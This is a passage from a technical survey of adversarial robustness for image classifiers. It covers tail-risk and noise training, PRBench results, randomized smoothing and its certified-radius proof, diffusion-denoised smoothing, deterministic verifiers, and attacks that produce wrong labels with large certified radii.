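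Suppose ten random variants of an image have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8 and 3.0. Noise augmentation would train the model to lower their average, which is 0.7. With ρ = 20%, only the two largest losses count, so the CVaR is their average, 2.4. With ρ = 100%, the CVaR is the average of all ten losses, and with ρ = 10% it is the largest loss, 3.0. An attack on the same image might still find a loss of 9, because 3.0 is only the largest loss among ten random draws.

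To avoid sorting the losses, Robey and colleagues use an equivalent formula with a cutoff α:

CVaR_ρ = min over α of ( α + E[ max(loss − α, 0) ] / ρ )

In the example, α = 1.8 is one of the best cutoffs. Only the loss of 3.0 exceeds it, by 1.2, so the average excess over the ten variants is 0.12. This gives 1.8 + 0.12/0.2 = 2.4. During training, the algorithm raises α when more than a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it and lowers α when fewer do. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the losses above α and ignores the other variants.

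### Why noise training leaves adversarial examples

Robey and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel to CIFAR-10 test images and counted the images for which a network classified at least 99% of the noisy versions correctly. The share was 88.6% with tail-risk training, 82.3% with adversarial training using PGD, and 79.2% with ordinary training. On clean images, the tail-risk network's accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 94.4% for the ordinary network and 84.4% for the PGD-trained one. Under a PGD attack, however, the tail-risk network classified only 0.7% of the images correctly, while the PGD-trained network classified 47.1% correctly.

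The flat-boundary formula explains how a network can do well in noise but badly under attack. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.018 per pixel. If the decision boundary is flat and 0.086 away from an image, this noise causes a failure only one time in a million. An attack with the same limit per pixel can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74, twenty times as far. Training on noise therefore stops producing errors to learn from long before the boundary is out of an attacker's reach. Focusing only on the worst random changes helps very little, because even the worst of 20 barely moves the image towards the boundary.

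The same geometry underlies a theorem that Robey and colleagues present as an advantage of their approach. They consider two classes that form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, a linear classifier, and random changes from an ℓ2 ball of fixed radius. Requiring robustness to these changes increases the classifier's error. The increase shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if the classifier may fail on a fixed share ρ of the changes, however small, but it doesn't vanish if the classifier must handle all of them. Probabilistic robustness adds little error here because it requires only a small margin around an input. With a radius of 1, 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 1%, that margin is about 0.04, while worst-case robustness needs a margin of 1.

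### Results from PRBench

For PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models using 13 training methods, 10 network designs and 7 datasets. They limited changes to training images to 8/255 per pixel on every dataset except MNIST. They measured accuracy under several attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They also drew 100 random variants of each test image, with noise of up to 0.03 per pixel and then with larger noise. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10.

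| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Variants correct, noise up to 0.03 | Variants correct, noise up to 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| Tail-risk | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 27 |
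| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

After training with either noise-based method, the network had no measurable robustness to AutoAttack. All the methods that train on attacks also improved robustness to noise, and their advantage was largest at noise levels well beyond those used in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives probabilistic robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods.

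The tail-risk network kept 33.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but 0.0% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner with the same limit. A gap this large suggests that the network's gradients hindered PGD, as happened with many of the defences that later attacks broke.

In PRBench, training with Robey and colleagues' method took twice as long as training with PGD, because their method evaluates 20 random variants of every image. This also contradicts their claim that it needs considerably less computation than adversarial training.

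Adversarial training overfits more than noise training does. With PGD training, accuracy under attack was 25 points higher on the training images than on the test images. For variants with noise of up to 0.03, the gap between training and test images was 11.4 points after PGD training and 4.8 points after uniform-noise training. A developer who measures robustness on training images will therefore overestimate it, especially after adversarial training.

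### Training on the most persistent failure

AT-PR, a method from 2025, tries to improve probabilistic robustness by choosing which adversarial example to train on.

1. Run PGD from several random starting points to get a set of adversarial examples for one image. PRBench uses five.
2. For each example, estimate the size of the largest surrounding region in which every input fails.
3. Train on the example with the largest region.

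Zhao proposed this radius as a measure of persistence. An isolated adversarial example takes up a negligible share of the norm ball, so removing one should lower the local failure rate less than removing a large failing region.

The evidence that this selection helps is weak. On CIFAR-10, AT-PR had 2.5 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and slightly better results in noise, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 points lower and it took more than five times as long. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a ResNet-18 had 18.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after AT-PR and 22.9% after PGD training. AT-PR also did slightly worse there in the strongest noise.

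Zhang and colleagues built KL-PGD as a diagnostic by altering one part of PGD training. Its attack searches for the change that moves the network's class probabilities furthest from its prediction on the clean image, instead of the change with the highest loss on the correct label. KL-PGD does not test whether failures persist, yet on CIFAR-10 it nearly matched AT-PR in noise and did slightly better on clean images and under AutoAttack, in about a sixth of the time. AT-PR's gains over PGD may therefore have little to do with persistence. Five of AT-PR's seven authors also worked on PRBench, so an unfair implementation probably does not explain AT-PR's modest results.

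### Counting the images that a network already gets wrong

PRBench measures robustness to noise only on images that the network classifies correctly when clean. This favours networks with low clean accuracy. For example, the PGD-trained network misclassifies 16% of clean CIFAR-10 images, many of which probably lie close to the decision boundary, and its noise score excludes all of the misclassified images.

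Zhang and colleagues defend leaving out misclassified images by arguing that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. That is true, but Robey and colleagues' formula already counts such images as failures, because it compares every variant with the correct label. Leaving them out makes sense for studying how noise affects correct answers, but an engineer who wants to know how often the classifier will be wrong has to include them.

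Multiplying PRBench's scores by clean accuracy counts every misclassified clean image as a failure. The two papers can then be roughly compared by the share of all CIFAR-10 images for which the classifier labels at least 99% of noisy variants correctly.

| Training | Robey and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 79.2% | 89.4% |
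| Tail-risk | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 82.3% | 82.2% |

The two papers report nearly the same results for PGD training, and in both the best noise-based method beats it, though they differ on which method that is. Tail-risk training had a clean accuracy of 89.9% in PRBench and 93.8% in the original paper, which may mean that Zhang and colleagues used a smaller ρ. Uniform noise had no effect in one paper and clearly helped in the other, so a developer should try it before methods that need more computation.

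Small differences in these scores mean little for individual images. With 100 variants per image, an image passes the 99% test if at most one variant fails. An image with a true failure rate of 2% should fail the test, but it passes about 40% of the time.

### Larger images, larger networks and other noise

With the same adjustment, whether adversarial training helps against noise depends heavily on the images and the network. The next table gives the adjusted share of correct variants at PRBench's highest noise level, which changes each pixel by up to 0.12. ViT-Large is a network with 307 million parameters, pretrained on other images. ImageNet-50 is a set of photographs, 224 pixels wide, in 50 classes.

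| Data and network | Ordinary training | Uniform noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.6% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Large | 86.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-18 | 69.9% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

PGD training does best only for the small network on small images, and only in strong noise. With noise of up to 0.08, uniform-noise training does better, at 85.6% compared with 82.1%. On ImageNet-50, the ordinary network outperforms every adversarially trained one at all the noise levels tested. A likely reason is that a larger photograph shows the same object with many more pixels, so independent noise on each pixel averages out. Adversarial training then has few noise failures to fix, but it still lowers clean accuracy, by about 17 points for PGD on ImageNet-50.

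None of this protects the ordinary networks against an attacker. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both larger ones to 0%, while accuracy was 43.1% for the PGD-trained ViT-Large and 31.8% for the PGD-trained ImageNet-50 network.

The training noise also matters. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on Gaussian noise classified 79.6% of all variants correctly under uniform noise of up to 0.12, about the same as after PGD training. Its clean accuracy was 93.3%. The Gaussian noise was probably harsher than uniform noise at the same limit, since ordinary networks also failed on it more often. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, networks were tested in noise of up to four times the limit they trained with, so a developer who expects noise that strong could train on it.

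Even without any adjustment, MNIST is an exception to the claim that adversarial training gives the best results in noise. At the highest level of Gaussian noise tested on MNIST, a limit of 0.45, a network trained on Laplace noise (which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise) classified 99.5% of variants correctly, compared with 90.4% for a PGD-trained network. Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training didn't help an MNIST network in noise.

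All three noise distributions in PRBench change each pixel independently. The benchmark doesn't cover fog, blur or rotation, and robustness to small pixel changes may not carry over to these changes. It didn't carry over to the worst-case rotations that Engstrom and colleagues tested, so a developer should measure robustness to random rotations separately.

Dai, Mo and colleagues argue in *TWINFUZZ* that adversarial training on a fixed attack often leaves a network weak against different or stronger ones. Their method starts from adversarial examples on which a robust network and a more vulnerable one give the same label, uses gradients to generate more difficult inputs, and retrains the robust network on them. They report that this improves robustness to attacks not used in training and lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points across 13 combinations of dataset and network. Because the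 method uses gradients to find failures, these results don't show that retraining on failures found with random noise would work as well.

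## Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

In PRBench, networks trained with random noise had no measurable robustness to strong attacks. The same kind of training is much more effective if the classifier then takes a vote over noisy copies of each input. This combination, called randomized smoothing, comes with a proof that no change within a certain ℓ2 distance can alter the outcome of the vote.

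### The smoothed classifier

Any classifier f can serve as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g labels an input x with the class that f returns most often for noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c )

Here η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel and every input. If f classifies 90% of a digit's noisy copies as "3", 6% as "8" and 4% as "5", then g returns "3", even if f classifies the original image as "8".

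A small change to the image can't shift the vote by much, because the cloud of noisy copies moves with the image and the new cloud overlaps the old one. With σ = 0.5, moving the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 changes each class's share of the vote by at most 8 percentage points. In the example, the attacker can at most reduce "3" to 82% and raise "8" to 14%, which isn't enough to change the result. The 8-point limit holds for every base classifier and any number of pixels.

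Cao and Gong had used a similar vote in 2017 without proving anything about it. The first proof came from research on privacy.

### A guarantee borrowed from differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the people whose records are in a database. It requires an algorithm to add enough random noise that its answers hardly depend on any single record. If two databases d and d′ differ in one record, then for every set S of possible answers,

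P( answer from d is in S ) ≤ m · P( answer from d′ is in S ) + b

where m is a little above 1 and b is close to 0. (The usual notation is e^ε for m and δ for b.)

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as records. Its method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, then averages the network's class scores over many noisy runs. With enough noise for a given size of change, the average scores of an image and of any version altered by up to that amount satisfy the differential privacy inequality.

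Suppose m = 1.5 and b = 0.05, and the average scores are 0.80 for "3" and 0.15 for "8". After the change, "3" still has at least (0.80 − 0.05)/1.5 = 0.50, and "8" has at most 1.5 × 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.275, so the label stays "3". In general, the label can't change if

highest average > m² × second-highest average + (1 + m) × b

PixelDP was the first provable defence to work on networks large enough for ImageNet. It can protect an existing network without changing it, by adding the noise in a separately trained autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) placed before it. But the guarantee was much weaker than it needed to be.

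### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. Let p_A be the share of the most frequent class and p_B the share of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.06) = −1.55. For the digit with 90% of votes for "3" and 6% for "8", σ = 0.5 gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.55) = 0.71.

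If only p_A is known, the runner-up could have all the remaining votes. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A simplifies the formula to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

which gives 0.64 for the same digit. With the same shares of 90% and 10%, the differential-privacy argument guarantees a radius of only about 0.2.

The radius R doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, but larger images can still be classified correctly with more noise. Shrinking a photograph from 224 to 56 pixels wide by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels divides the noise by four. A network could therefore classify the larger version with about four times as much noise per pixel, which would increase R because R grows in proportion to σ.

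### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, "3" and "not 3". Suppose we know only that f labels 90% of the noisy copies of x "3", and an attacker then moves the image by δ. We need to find which base classifier, among all those that meet the 90% condition, loses the most votes for "3" after the move.

Choosing a classifier here means choosing which points to label "3". Those points must include 90% of the noisy copies around x. In the worst case, they include as few as possible of the noisy copies around x + δ. Moving the image makes some points more likely and others less likely, by a factor of

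exp( td/σ² − d²/(2σ²) )

where d is the length of δ, and t is how far the point lies from x in the direction of δ. With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.3, a point at t = 0.5 becomes 1.52 times as likely, while a point at t = −0.5 becomes 0.46 times as likely. Nothing else about the point matters.

Suppose the classifier labels one region "3" and another region, with smaller t, "not 3". If the two regions contain equal shares of the noisy copies around x, we can swap their labels without changing the 90%. The swap lowers the share of "3" around x + δ, because moving from x to x + δ makes the region with smaller t less likely relative to the other. No such swap is possible once every point labelled "3" has a smaller t than every other point, which makes the boundary flat and perpendicular to δ. This is essentially the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests.

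The rest is simple, because a flat boundary affects only one direction. A 90% share puts the boundary at a distance of σ Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from x. After the image moves a distance d towards it, the share of "3" is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

The worst-case base classifier gives "3" 75% of the votes after a change of length d = 0.3 and exactly half after a change of length d = 0.64. Every other base classifier with the same starting share gives "3" at least as many votes, so "3" wins for every change shorter than 0.64.

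With more than two classes, the argument applies to both the leading class and the runner-up. The leading class keeps at least the share above, and the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ ). Setting these two bounds equal and solving for d gives the theorem's R.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to predict the distance to a classifier's nearest error, but that prediction works only if the boundary is nearly flat. In randomized smoothing, the expression gives a guarantee for any boundary, but only for the vote over noisy copies of x. The base classifier may still have errors much closer to x.

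Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about f, because the flat-boundary classifier fits the known vote shares and its vote changes just beyond R. A real network's boundary is rarely the worst possible one, so the label may stay the same well beyond R.

### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling.

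1. Draw a small sample of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most frequent label.
2. Draw a new, larger sample of n copies, such as 100,000, and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound p_L on the label's true share, with a chance of error α, such as 0.001.
4. If p_L is above one half, return the label and the certified radius σ Φ⁻¹(p_L). Otherwise, abstain.

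The second sample has to be new because the winning label, like an image picked for its many failures, has often benefited from luck.

The procedure returns its largest possible radius when the vote is unanimous. In that case p_L = α^(1/n), by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. The results for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 are as follows.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the vote share | Certified radius |
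|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Using a hundred times as many copies raises the radius from about 1.2 to about 1.9. The radius shrinks noticeably if a few copies get a different label. If 10 of 1,000 do, the lower bound falls to about 97.6% and the radius to about 1.0.

The proof is exact, but the sampling adds a small chance of error. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance per image of returning a radius within which the smoothed classifier's label can change. If a tester certifies 500 images, the expected number of such errors is at most 0.5.

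A label can have a certified radius and still be wrong. If the classifier labeled image B, the handwritten 7, as "1" under Gaussian noise as often as it did under the earlier noise, the procedure would certify "1". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images whose certified label is correct and whose certified radius is at least a stated size.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 photographs at over 1,500 GPU-hours. A separate procedure, which predicts a label without certifying it, can use far fewer copies. It draws one set of noisy copies and abstains if a statistical test cannot separate the two leading labels. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per photograph, got 65% right and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%.

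### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if the base classifier can classify noisy images correctly. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, nearly 200 times a certified radius of 0.5. A network with ordinary training was not trained on such noisy images and may not classify them correctly.

Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ as the vote. Similar training failed in PRBench, but the uniform noise there was only about one fourteenth as strong as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 and, more importantly, the networks classified each image without a vote. To fool the smoothed classifier, an attacker has to change the outcome of the vote, so an isolated error near the image is not enough.

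Raising σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on clean photographs. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier got 67% of clean photographs right with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. But with σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a radius of only 0.95.

Salman and colleagues improved the training in 2019 with a method called SmoothAdv. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adversarial training on examples that fool the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. A vote has no useful gradient, so the attack follows the gradient of the class probabilities averaged over several noisy copies, much as EOT averages over camera angles. Training on these examples increases the distance from the image to the points where the vote changes, which also raises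 the vote share at the image.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collects the published results. At a radius of 0.5, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10. Several later training methods got similar results, including MACER, which trains the network to increase the certified radius directly and reached 57% on ImageNet at the same radius.

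### Removing the noise first

Retraining a large network for each σ takes a lot of computation. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier h:

f(x + η) = h( denoise(x + η) )

The theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single base classifier, f. It assumes nothing about how f works, so the guarantee holds even if the denoiser makes mistakes, although too many mistakes shrink the certified radius. With denoisers trained for this purpose, certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a radius of 0.5.

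Carlini and colleagues replaced these denoisers with diffusion models, which were already very good at removing noise because that is how they generate pictures. A diffusion model learns from images at many stages of corruption. At stage t, it sees

√αₜ · (clean image) + √(1 − αₜ) · (Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1)

To label one noisy copy, the method works as follows.

1. Find the stage whose ratio of noise to image matches σ, which means that (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ².
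2. Multiply the noisy copy by √αₜ, so that it looks like the model's training images at that stage.
3. Run the denoiser once to get an estimate of the clean image.
4. Label the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

The diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1 on theirs. The matching stage has αₜ = 0.5, which weights the image and the noise equally.

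Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, adding a little new noise each time. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was much faster and gave more accurate labels. They suggest that repeated steps can only destroy information about the original image, because the model fills in details of its own.

Without training anything, they reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. Part of the gain came from the classifier, which was a much stronger network than the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues used and had been trained on extra data. At a radius of 3, they reached only 13.1%, while an earlier method without a denoiser had reached 23.4%.

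Hedayatnia and colleagues trace much of the weakness at large radii to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. If the true noise is σ times a random vector e, and the model estimates that vector as ê, the denoised image is

x + σ · (e − ê)

so the same error in the estimate does more damage when σ is larger. Training the classifier on denoised images helps it get used to these errors. Their method goes further and looks for noise that causes especially harmful ones. It starts from random noise, adjusts it with a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, denoises the result and trains the classifier on it.

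They compared three versions of the same system on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 62% without retraining, 68% after training on ordinary denoised images, and 74% with their method. At a radius of 3, it was 13%, 22% and 29%. These figures come from only 100 photographs, so the 95% interval for the 74% runs from 64% to 82%. The method probably helps, since accuracy improved at every radius they report, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

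### Certified accuracy since 2018

An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 out of 255 each. The first table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. It includes DiffSmooth (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which adds a further round of local smoothing after the diffusion model.

| Method, ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
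|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018) | 16% | – | – | – |
| Noise training (2019) | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Purpose-built denoiser (2020) | 33% | 6% | – | – |
| Best other training methods (2020–2022) | 57% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no retraining (2022) | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth (2023) | – | 53.0% | – | – |
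| Training on harmful denoiser errors (2025) | 74% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The second table covers CIFAR-10, where researchers usually report smaller radii.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018) | 22% | 2% | – | – |
| Noise training (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 38.3% |
| Diffusion denoiser, retrained classifier (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
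| Training on harmful denoiser errors (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose from 16% to about 74% in seven years. Ordinary networks have almost no protection against changes of that size.

On CIFAR-10, the 2022 system still has the highest figures in the table up to a radius of 0.5, ahead of the 2025 method. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier on that dataset to make the comparison with older methods fairer, so the table doesn't show how well their training would work with the larger one.

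Most rows also combine several classifiers, because researchers report the best σ for each radius. For example, the 49% and 12% for noise training on ImageNet come from σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, so a single classifier does not achieve both.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, try to solve this by choosing σ separately for each image. An attacker might then change σ by changing the image. The theorem still holds if σ is constant within the certified radius, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add.

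Their proof uses another form of the theorem. If p(x) is the share of votes for a given class, then moving the image by d changes Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by at most d/σ. This limits how fast the vote can change, and deriving the limit doesn't require finding the worst base classifier.

On ImageNet, the method reached 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 33.6% at 1.5, compared with 55.8% and 30.8% for the best earlier method that varies σ. A diffusion denoiser with a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than both, with 64.4% and 34.8%. But that classifier can't certify anything at a radius of 2, because even a unanimous vote of the 10,000 copies used in these tests gives a radius of only 1.6. The newer variable-σ method certified 17.0% at a radius of 2. Choosing σ for each image is therefore useful for covering a wide range of radii with one system, not for getting the highest figure at a given radius.

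Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine noise with a network whose scores can change only slowly as the input changes. They report 55.6% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, which is well below the diffusion results but higher than the other defences they compare it with. That comparison seems to contain an error, because it gives plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 a certified accuracy of 0% at this radius, while Cohen and colleagues measured 49%. The ImageNet figures for plain smoothing match theirs at twice the stated radius, so the columns may be mislabelled.

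### Deterministic verification

Verifiers offer another kind of proof, which involves no sampling and covers the network itself instead of a vote. PARADE used one to find regions where every image fails. Verifiers commonly use bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take, calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the limit can alter the label.

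The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose two pixels have values x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. One unit computes u = x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0 and 0.4, and another passes on v = x₂. The class score is u + v, which equals x₁, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A verifier that keeps only the separate ranges of u and v computes a range of 0.2 to 0.8, which is three times as wide. If the rival class has a fixed score of 0.35, the label can't change within these ranges, but the verifier fails to prove it.

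Such errors build up from layer to layer, so a verifier can fail to confirm that a deep network is robust even when it is. More careful methods track how the units depend on each other, which takes more computation. Exact methods give a definite answer for every input, but according to Cohen and colleagues, nobody had shown by 2019 that they could handle networks with more than about 100,000 units. Sun and colleagues still describe deterministic methods as scaling poorly to large models. Verifiers also need access to the network's weights and often have to be adapted for new types of layer, while smoothing needs only the labels the network outputs.

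On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a deterministic method by Wong and colleagues, which trains a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. When both used the same small network design, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. With a larger network, which the deterministic method couldn't handle, smoothing did better at every radius. Cohen and colleagues think the training for provability restricted the small network too much for it to learn the task well.

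*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives a more recent comparison on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. It reports a certified accuracy of 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 runs of the network per image, and 35.0% for a deterministic method that needs only one run. The deterministic figure comes from a 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues, whose network limits how fast its scores can change instead of relying on bound propagation. The two networks have different designs, so the 21-point gap is only a rough guide to how the methods compare. The smoothing figure also allows a 5% chance of error per image, while the deterministic proof allows none.

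## What a smoothing certificate leaves out

A label with a certified radius can still be wrong, and an attacker can search for images that get a wrong label with a large radius.

### Certified wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built such a search and called it the Shadow Attack. Most attacks keep the change δ inside a small norm ball. The Shadow Attack drops that limit and instead penalises changes that a person would notice. For each wrong label it looks for the δ that minimises

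(average loss for the wrong label over noisy copies of x + δ) + λ₁·C(δ) + λ₂·TV(δ) + λ₃·D(δ)

C is large if the change shifts the overall level of a colour channel, TV is large if neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, and D is large if red, green and blue change differently. Keeping all three small leaves mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which can be large in ℓ2 distance and still look natural. The attack averages over 400 noisy copies, much as EOT averages over camera angles, so it in effect searches for persistent failures.

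The table gives the average certified radius of unaltered images and of images altered to get a wrong label.

| Images | σ | Unaltered | Altered, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger radii than the labels of unaltered images. With σ = 0.5, a system that accepts any label with a radius of at least 0.5 would accept a typical altered image and reject a typical unaltered one. Ghiasi and colleagues also claim larger radii for the wrong labels on ImageNet, but their figures show this only for σ = 0.25, and only by a small margin. They tried only ten target labels on ImageNet to save computation, so a full search might find larger radii.

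These certificates are all true. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.47, and an altered copy gets a different label with a radius of 0.65. The two balls can't overlap, so the images are at least 1.12 apart. The altered copy's certificate rules out that someone made the copy by changing a differently labelled image by less than 0.65. But the attacker made a larger change, and someone who sees only the altered copy can't tell. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a network whose guarantees come from bound propagation, so the problem isn't specific to smoothing.

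Certificates can also help an attacker who wants the smallest possible change, since he needn't search inside the certified radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that exploits certificates, which produced minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks. Its median change was over 10% smaller.

### The vote and the base classifier

The guarantee covers the vote, not the base classifier, so it doesn't apply if a company certifies the vote but then runs the base classifier once on each image to save time.

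The certificate also concerns an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. If a label gets 90% of the ideal vote on an image and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64. After a change of length 0.6, the theorem guarantees only that the label keeps about 53% of the vote. If its share is that low and one other label gets the rest, a system that allows a 0.1% chance of error needs about 2,600 copies to have a 50% chance of returning a label. With 100 copies, it will nearly always abstain. An attacker who can't force a wrong label inside the certified radius may therefore still be able to force an abstention.

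### Limits on changes to every pixel

The certified radius R is an ℓ2 distance. If an attacker changes each of d pixel values by at most ε, the ℓ2 distance is at most ε√d, so the label is also safe from ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d.

For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388. An ℓ2 radius of 3 therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0077, or about 2/255, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only a third of one grey level. To cover the common limit of 8/255, the ℓ2 radius R would have to be 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, R is only about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, over three times the range from black to white.

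*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that switching to a different kind of noise can't remove the factor of √d if the noise is independent on each pixel. The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. With σ = 0.5, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 388 = 194. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 1/255, the total rises by 590, or three standard deviations, which can reduce a label's share of the vote from 99% to about 24%. The shape of the noise makes little difference because the sum of so many independent numbers follows a bell curve anyway.

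Uniform noise works well for estimating failure rates but is much worse for certificates. Kumar and colleagues prove that if each pixel gets uniform noise between −b and b, the certified ℓ2 radius is always below 2b/√d. For the photograph with b = 0.5, this limit is 0.0026, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

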